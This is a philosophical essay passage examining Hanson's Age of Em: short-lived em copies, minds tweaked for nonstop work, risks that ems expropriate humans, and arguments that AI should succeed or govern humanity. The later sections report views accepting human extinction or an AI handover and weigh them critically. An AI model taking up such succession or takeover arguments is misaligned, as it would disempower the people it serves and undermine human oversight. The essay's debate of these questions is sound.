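A verdict on em lives also has to account for spurs, which are short-lived copies of an em. In *Book Review*, an essay on *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes how far employers could take their use. In one scenario, a hospital saves a copy of a surgeon after a good night's sleep. It runs the copy until it tires, deletes it and starts again from the saved version, so the surgeon never needs another night's sleep. In another, an em spends every day on holiday, while each morning its employer makes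 a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully, although 99.9 percent of the ems are at work at any moment.

Hanson compares the end of a spur to a party that a drinker later forgets. Alexander explains that ems might agree because, with a thousand other copies around, going to sleep and not waking up may feel like handing over to another version of oneself. He adds that it hardly matters whether they are right, because the ems who think this way will be the ones who volunteer. That is true if the question is whether the practice would spread, but it doesn't help us judge whether the practice is good, because the ems were again selected for having this attitude.

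The comparison also leaves out that the drinker wakes up the next day and the spur does not. Someone who shares Hanson's view can reply that the original wakes up and is the same person as the spur in every way that matters. Whether that is true depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have not settled.

To see how the two readings affect the total, suppose a spur lasts *T* hours with a welfare of *h* per hour, and its ending is bad by an amount *D*. It then adds

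*hT* − *D*.

If ending a spur is only forgetting, the harm *D* is zero and a pleasant hour of work counts like any other. If it is a death, *D* might be large compared with so short a life. Even if the ending is only as bad as losing one good day, an hour-long spur adds one good hour and subtracts the value of 24 good hours. An economy that runs mostly on such spurs would then make the world worse, even though the work is pleasant.

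A utilitarian who counts only experiences can avoid this result even if the ending is a death. When a spur stops, its hardware can run another em, whose experiences replace those the spur would have had. Only the dread of ending would then count against the practice, and Hanson thinks that dread depends mostly on framing and psychology. Whether the ending is a death therefore matters most to people who think it is bad to end someone's life and plans even if someone equally happy replaces them.

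Alexander's holiday example also gives a reason to trust ems' own reports less. If you asked any of the thousand working copies how satisfied it was with its life, it would look back on years of leisure, and its answer would leave out nearly all the time the copies spend working.

### Lives of nothing but work

Alexander worries most about how tweaks to ems' minds would affect them at work. Stimulants already focus the mind, but they are addictive and can damage health. A simulated drug could act only on chosen parts of an em's brain, and the employer could reload a backup if something went wrong. Researchers could test each tweak on thousands of identical copies. An em who began to wonder about philosophy on the job would get a larger dose. Employers might also control the part of the brain that produces reward, so that a worker would never want to think about anything except the task, a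 condition Alexander considers more abject than slavery.

These ems need not suffer. If employers used the reward switch generously, someone who measures welfare by pleasure would have to rate their lives very highly, and Alexander partly concedes this. His objection assumes that a good life needs more than pleasure.

He sees such a world as a step towards what he calls an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from his reading of the writer Nick Land. A company that makes batteries for electric cars might replace its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, and an automated fund might buy its shares. Its customers might then be other automated companies, which use the batteries in trucks that carry raw materials. If every company did the same, the economy could grow across the galaxy without serving anybody.

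Alexander (2016) was less sure of this in *Ascended Economy?*. A mining company could in principle sell steel to a robot maker and use the money to buy mining robots, forever. But companies begin by selling to people, or to other companies that do, so he thought such a loop would form only by accident and that humans would remain the ultimate shareholders. The comparison with ems is also weak because, if ems are conscious and enjoy their work, the economy does serve somebody. Alexander's case therefore depends on showing that minds which only work have little or nothing good in their lives.

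In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that such minds would not be the most productive. He argued that breaks raise output even in well-motivated workers, and that people notice hidden problems and opportunities when their minds wander. Love and sex, he added, help people form and maintain relationships, which often matter more to a career than focusing on the immediate task. Alexander himself has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson thinks an em economy would want many copies of him much as he is, and says we admire people like him. Caplan expects owners to copy the most "robot-like" humans, but Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like that.

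The point about breaks is the weakest, because Hanson also expects employers to use short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. He estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores it at 1 percent a minute, so a worker needs to rest for roughly a tenth of the day. But an employer who deletes a tired copy and starts a fresh one doesn't need to give breaks. The points about love and wandering thoughts are stronger, because both help in long careers, which hour-long copies can't replace.

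Hanson's appeal to admiration shows that a life full of work can be good. However, Alexander chooses what to write about, and a commenter on Hanson's reply asked whether ems would have any time for work that nobody would buy. An em that has to earn its running costs might have almost none.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, takes the worry further. Play, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in the future the most successful way to live might be nonstop drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". In a worse scenario, uploaded minds rent modules to replace their own skills, first for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for making decisions. Minds that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result might be enormous wealth and intelligence but nobody conscious to benefit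 from it.

Animals and people also do many apparently useless things to show off their fitness or wealth, but Bostrom doubts that this would preserve music and humour among digital minds. Much of this display exists to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying don't need them. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly would also be a more efficient way to prove its qualities. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He allows that the most efficient arrangement might still be a mind of roughly human scope, but he claims that we have no good reason to rely on that.

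Hanson's reply to Alexander is strongest while engineers cannot redesign minds. If they can only make small tweaks, it is cheaper to keep love and curiosity than to replace the functions those traits serve. Once engineers can redesign minds, they can look for other ways to get the same benefits. Hanson accepts this limit. He offers no long-term assurances, and in 1994 he wrote that the era would end when people could substantially reorganise minds.

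Tweaks could add up to something similar before then. Another commenter pointed out that a version of an em that does the same work with 10 percent less computing power could take over its industry, so research on tweaks would be very profitable. Typical ems would have up to 2,000 subjective years to do this research.

The timing matters because most ems live late in the era. If their numbers double every month along with the economy, the first year of a two-year era contains about one four-thousandth of the era's em life. If tweaks turn most ems into single-minded workers by the end of that year, Hanson's reply would hold for almost no ems.

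## Humans, descendants and AI successors

Few of the world's roughly eight billion humans could earn a wage once ems competed for their jobs. Hanson thinks they could still live well, because humans own everything from which the em economy would grow. As a group, they could keep their land, shares and patents and live on the returns. In a passage that Caplan reprints in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans become the retirees of the em world.

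Hanson argues that we don't kill today's retirees and take their savings partly because that would threaten the legal and financial order everyone relies on, and partly because we have close ties to many of them. Ems might spare humans for the same reasons if both use the same courts and markets. Retired ems would also be vulnerable if property stopped being safe.

This hope applies only to people with property. Hanson writes that humans without assets, charity or government support are "likely to starve". He adds that redistribution would be easier than it is now, because taxing one retired human to feed another would not discourage anyone from working.

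Hanson expects even the owners' share of the economy to shrink, because humans would invest less well than ems and spend more of their returns. Suppose, for illustration, that humans start out owning everything, the economy doubles every month and human wealth doubles every two months. After a year humans are 64 times richer but own less than 2 percent of the economy. After two years they are about 4,000 times richer and own about one part in 4,000. Ems would gain less by seizing such a small share, but it would also leave humans with little influence.

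Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a possible, poorer retirement in which most humans scrape by on savings or state subsidies and can't afford the available anti-ageing medicine. In *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's organiser thought this unlikely if humans have some capital, keep most of it and don't multiply too fast.

In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Baum on Age of Em*, Baum doubted that humans would keep their wealth, arguing that ems so much smarter than them could surely trick or threaten them out of it. Hanson replied that some people have always been much smarter than others, yet the less smart have usually kept their property, and that wealth and intelligence are only weakly correlated today. This is a fair answer to the claim that the cleverest always take everything. But clever people today think at about the same speed as their neighbours, whereas a typical em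 could spend a subjective year on a plan while a human was at work for the day.

### The chance of expropriation

Caplan tried to put a number on the danger. Ems experience millennia in one calendar year, he wrote, so even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year is around 40 percent. If the risk is the same for every generation and independent of what happened before, the chance over *n* generations is

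1 − 0.995^*n*.

This reaches 39 percent at 100 generations. But a typical em lives 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year, so 100 generations in that time would last only ten subjective years each. With 30-year generations, there would be about 33, and the chance would be 15 percent. Caplan's figure of 100 would fit 30-year generations if ems ran at 3,000 times human speed. Generations could also be much longer than 30 years, since ems don't age physically and can work for a few subjective centuries.

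| Length of an em generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance in one year | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 30 subjective years | 33 | 15% | 28% |
| 200 subjective years | 5 | 2.5% | 5% |

The 0.5 percent is only an example, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If we don't know whether em institutions are the kind that protect human property, each generation that respects it is evidence that the next will too, so the total risk grows more slowly. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that the risk would instead rise, because within a few generations ems would develop a separate identity and social network, while humans would contribute nothing to the economy.

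The difference in speed between humans and ems gives his view some support. If a human took ten seconds to answer a question, a typical em would experience the wait as nearly three hours, which would make friendship difficult. However, Alexander suggests that retired ems, who run slowly and live on savings, would have much the same interests as humans and might use their political power to protect both groups.

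Hanson did not dispute the sum. He replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that even if humans survive the em era, he can say little about what follows. In a 2016 rejoinder on the economics site Econlib, Caplan asked again whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's reply leaves open a real chance that humans lose everything within two years, though nobody has good grounds for saying how large that chance is.

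Caplan himself isn't worried, because he expects owners to copy docile, robot-like people who would never rebel. If he is right, humans are safe, but the argument that ems would live good lives is weaker. Hanson's argument relied on ems keeping the curiosity, love and independence of the most productive people, and ems like that are the ones who might decide that humans own too much.

### From 5 to 4.9

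Caplan also asked Hanson to rate several futures and published the answers in another Econlib post (2016). On a scale from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best), Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans never build ems or any other AI and eventually go extinct naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the em era with a decent chance of continuing further, which would fall to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later.

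Caplan was appalled that Hanson could treat imminent human extinction as "a minor cost of progress". He said extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would do nothing to make up for it. He was also puzzled that Hanson, who would surely be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knows, felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

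In the comments, Hanson denied that he was indifferent. He wrote that if the total value of the future is huge, a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm". He added that Caplan's horror makes sense only to someone who thinks a thing must be made of the right atoms to be conscious or matter morally.

Hanson is right that a small fraction of a vast total can be an enormous loss, but his ratings imply that he would give up little to prevent it. Reaching the em era adds 3 points and human extinction subtracts 0.1, so saving humanity would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of reaching the em era by less than about 3.3 percentage points. Caplan's 40 percent risk of extinction would subtract just 0.04 points. Someone who accepts these ratings should want the em era even if it is certain to kill every human.

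The second part of his answer is too quick. Caplan does doubt that ems would be conscious, but someone who is sure they would be could still think that new lives elsewhere can't offset the wrong of killing eight billion people. On the total view they can, and the ratings seem to depend on something like that view.

The ratings also depend on the distant future, which the book leaves out. Hanson said he took Caplan to be asking about the value of the entire future, and he has written elsewhere that an em era would be far better able than ours to prevent the extinction of civilization. Much of the gap between 2 and 5 may therefore come from what happens after the em era, and the 5 does not measure whether ems live well.

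One reader pointed out that a civilization able to scan brains could probably also build human cells and bring the species back. That would soften the loss of the species, but it would not help the people who had died.

### The argument from descendants

Another of Hanson's answers to people who dislike the em world doesn't depend on adding up lives. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares them to parents considering disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. He says such parents should first look closely at how the child lives, to find out whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their core values or just an opinion they once picked up in support of something deeper.

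Hanson then applies this to history. Foragers often criticized the farmers who lived near them, and farmers criticized industrial culture. Many must have wanted to disown descendants who adopted those ways, and we would have advised them to study those descendants' lives first. Hanson asks us to study ems' lives before we disown them, and to listen to what they would criticize about us.

Caplan rejects the comparison because he, like almost everyone else, uses "descendants" to mean biological humans, which excludes ems. He also thinks human nature has hardly changed, because Shakespeare's characters seem as believable to him as modern ones. If he is right, values have changed less than Hanson suggests, so past changes are weaker evidence that we could come to accept a much larger one.

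Alexander accepts that our ancestors would have viewed us with horror, but denies that this obliges us to welcome whatever comes next. People who approve in advance of all future values irritate him, because they usually imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. He mentions a science-fiction story set in a pleasant future where rape is legal, which made readers furious with its author. Low crime, enough food and full employment don't guarantee a good future either, since *Brave New World* has all three. Our values may be provincial and arbitrary, he writes, but "they're my provincial arbitrary values", and he would sacrifice a great deal to defend them.

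Hanson's argument establishes a duty to look closely at the em world, which can expose superficial objections, as when someone pities ems for lacking bodies and then learns that they don't miss them. The argument doesn't show that the em world is good. We should expect residents of almost any lasting society, including a terrible one, to approve of their own way of life, and em society would also select its members for liking it.

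History is no general reason for approval either. Hanson notes that workers in rich countries accept far more open ranking and dominance than most foragers would have. A forager who foresaw our offices and recoiled might have been mistaken, or might have noticed a real harm that we no longer feel. To decide which, we have to ask whether such dominance is bad, and being the forager's descendants doesn't help us answer that.

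Hanson mostly claims no more than this. He grants that people who reject the em era may be true to their core values. If they study their descendants and still want to disown them, he "cannot confidently say" they are wrong.

### AI systems as descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". Evolution gave us a fear of powerful rivals who live alongside us, but also a willingness to support our descendants even when they differ from us. He thinks people are responding to AIs with that fear when they should be offering that support.

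The argument depends on Hanson's broad use of "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants. He says that most of these have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a liking for art and law, and those AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on when they help build their successors.

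In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson uses the general theory of Darwinian selection to define a thing's descendants as the similar future things that it causes to exist and that tend to do the same. Computer viruses and novels count, as do pebbles that you kick into other pebbles, though that lineage soon ends. Hanson thinks we should favour descendants that inherit more from us, need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria.

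A reader replied that using the word "descendant" more broadly doesn't make people care about the new things it covers. People care about their children because of instinct and tradition, neither of which leads them to care about AIs. The objection is sound, because if a kicked pebble counts as a descendant, then being a descendant doesn't by itself give something a claim on us. Whether it has one depends on Hanson's further tests. An AI that wiped out humanity would clearly fail his test about harming other descendants.

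Hanson's own analogy has a similar gap. He says it would be a mistake to keep everyone on Earth for fear that people who settle in space might one day overpower those who stay, because nobody lives in space yet and the settlers will be our descendants too. But he allows an exception for those who expect their personal descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, that exception covers nearly every parent, since no biological child is likely to compete well with machines at thinking.

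In a passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson also attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "simply fear of change". *AI is Acceleration* extends this argument by listing seven worries that he thinks people should have about the future even without AI. For example, descendants have always changed their values and become strong enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors. He argues that AI only makes such changes happen sooner, and that preventing them would take unprecedented power over our descendants.

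But speed is a large part of what people object to. Human parents have about two decades to influence a child before the child gains much power over them, and they die before most of the changes they would have hated. Squeezing many generations into one lifetime removes both protections. Hanson concedes that timing matters when he advises workers to insure against suddenly losing their jobs to AI.

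### For and against a successor

Others go further and want AI to replace us. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children", a phrase that Hanson borrowed. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that we guide our children without trying to control them like machines, and that AI will be no different. Jan Kulveit quotes both in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay against the view that AI should succeed humanity.

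Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, gives the most explicit version. He calls consciousness a flame that humanity carries like a torch, and asks why we shouldn't let AI take over if it could carry the flame further and have better experiences than any of ours. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor". In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in New York, and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Sigal Samuel describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). A researcher from one of the large AI companies told her that he could accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on.

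In Faggella's interview series of the same name on The Trajectory, Hanson warned that our civilization is losing its ability to adapt and that one that adapts better will probably replace it. Adaptability is a different test from Faggella's, since a civilization can be good at surviving without containing any experiences worth having.

Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is close to Alexander's defence of provincial values. Her answer explains why humans may refuse to step aside for something superior. But conscious AIs would be valuable to themselves as well, and her answer gives no way to settle a conflict between them and us. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, fears that utilitarians at AI companies would favour the AIs and risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful ones.

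Kulveit spends most of his essay on why such ideas spread. He argues that people who build AI know it may be dangerous and want to think of themselves as good, so a belief that makes them heroes of cosmic progress relieves the conflict between the two. One commenter objected that you could explain away concern about AI safety in much the same way, and that it is bad form to speculate about opponents' motives before answering their arguments. The commenter is right that the explanation has no bearing on whether succession would be good.

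The brief list of counter-arguments at the end of the essay is more useful. Kulveit observes that advocates often argue that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the likely default kind is good. Humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and choosing a handover then would be very different from being forced into one by competition. We also understand consciousness too poorly to risk replacing the only beings we are sure have it. Finally, most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery.

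A milder proposal keeps humans alive but puts AI in charge. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls this "handoverism" and reports that many people in San Francisco see it as one of the better outcomes. She quotes a recent essay in which Alexander says he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if we were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared our values. This is consistent with his 2016 defence of provincial values, because an aligned AI would defend those values, whereas competition among ems would wear them away. Teslo objects that it's unclear how we could ever verify that an AI was aligned, and that most of humanity has not consented to the handover.

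The idea is already controversial inside the industry. Connor Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Anthropic's chief executive had rejected it the week before, but argues that Amodei's earlier writing suggests otherwise.

### What carries over from ems to AI

Hanson's economics applies to AI with few changes. Software that can do a worker's job is as easy to copy as an em, so wages should fall towards the cost of running it, which he expects to be well below what a human needs to live. The argument from numbers also applies, since AIs could be at least as numerous as ems.

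It is harder to show that anyone would benefit if our successors were AIs rather than ems. An em reproduces the workings of a brain that we have every reason to think was conscious. If a computer can be conscious at all, an em is the best candidate, and when it reports being happy, the report comes from the same kind of process that produces ours. A language model has learned from billions of human descriptions of happiness, so it could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. Hanson accepts that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. He replies that we have always risked losing consciousness as we change our bodies and surroundings. But an AI might share none of the brain's structure, while a change such as a new diet leaves the brain almost entirely as it was.

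His own ratings show how much depends on this. Let *c* be the chance that AI successors are conscious and live as well as he expects ems to, and suppose that a future with nobody conscious in it rates 0. Replacing humanity with AI then beats never building AI only if

4.9*c* > 2,

which requires *c* to be above about 41 percent. The threshold is far higher if the alternative is to wait, as Kulveit suggests, until we understand consciousness better. Waiting costs little unless it greatly reduces the chance of ever building a good successor.

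The argument from descendants is weaker for AI successors for the same reason. Foragers, farmers and office workers share a human nature, and ems would share it too until engineers learned to redesign them, so it makes sense to ask what a typical em enjoys and takes pride in. With an AI successor, we would first have to find out whether it has a point of view at all.

Some people who reject AI successors would still accept something like ems. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, who criticizes both these people and supporters of AI successors, writes that many technologists want posthumans to be "extensions of us" and hope to upload their own minds. Hanson's world would disappoint most of them, because competition would fill it with copies of about a thousand people. Almost no one alive today would have a copy among the trillions of working ems. For people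 without one, ems would also be successors, though far more human than AI successors.
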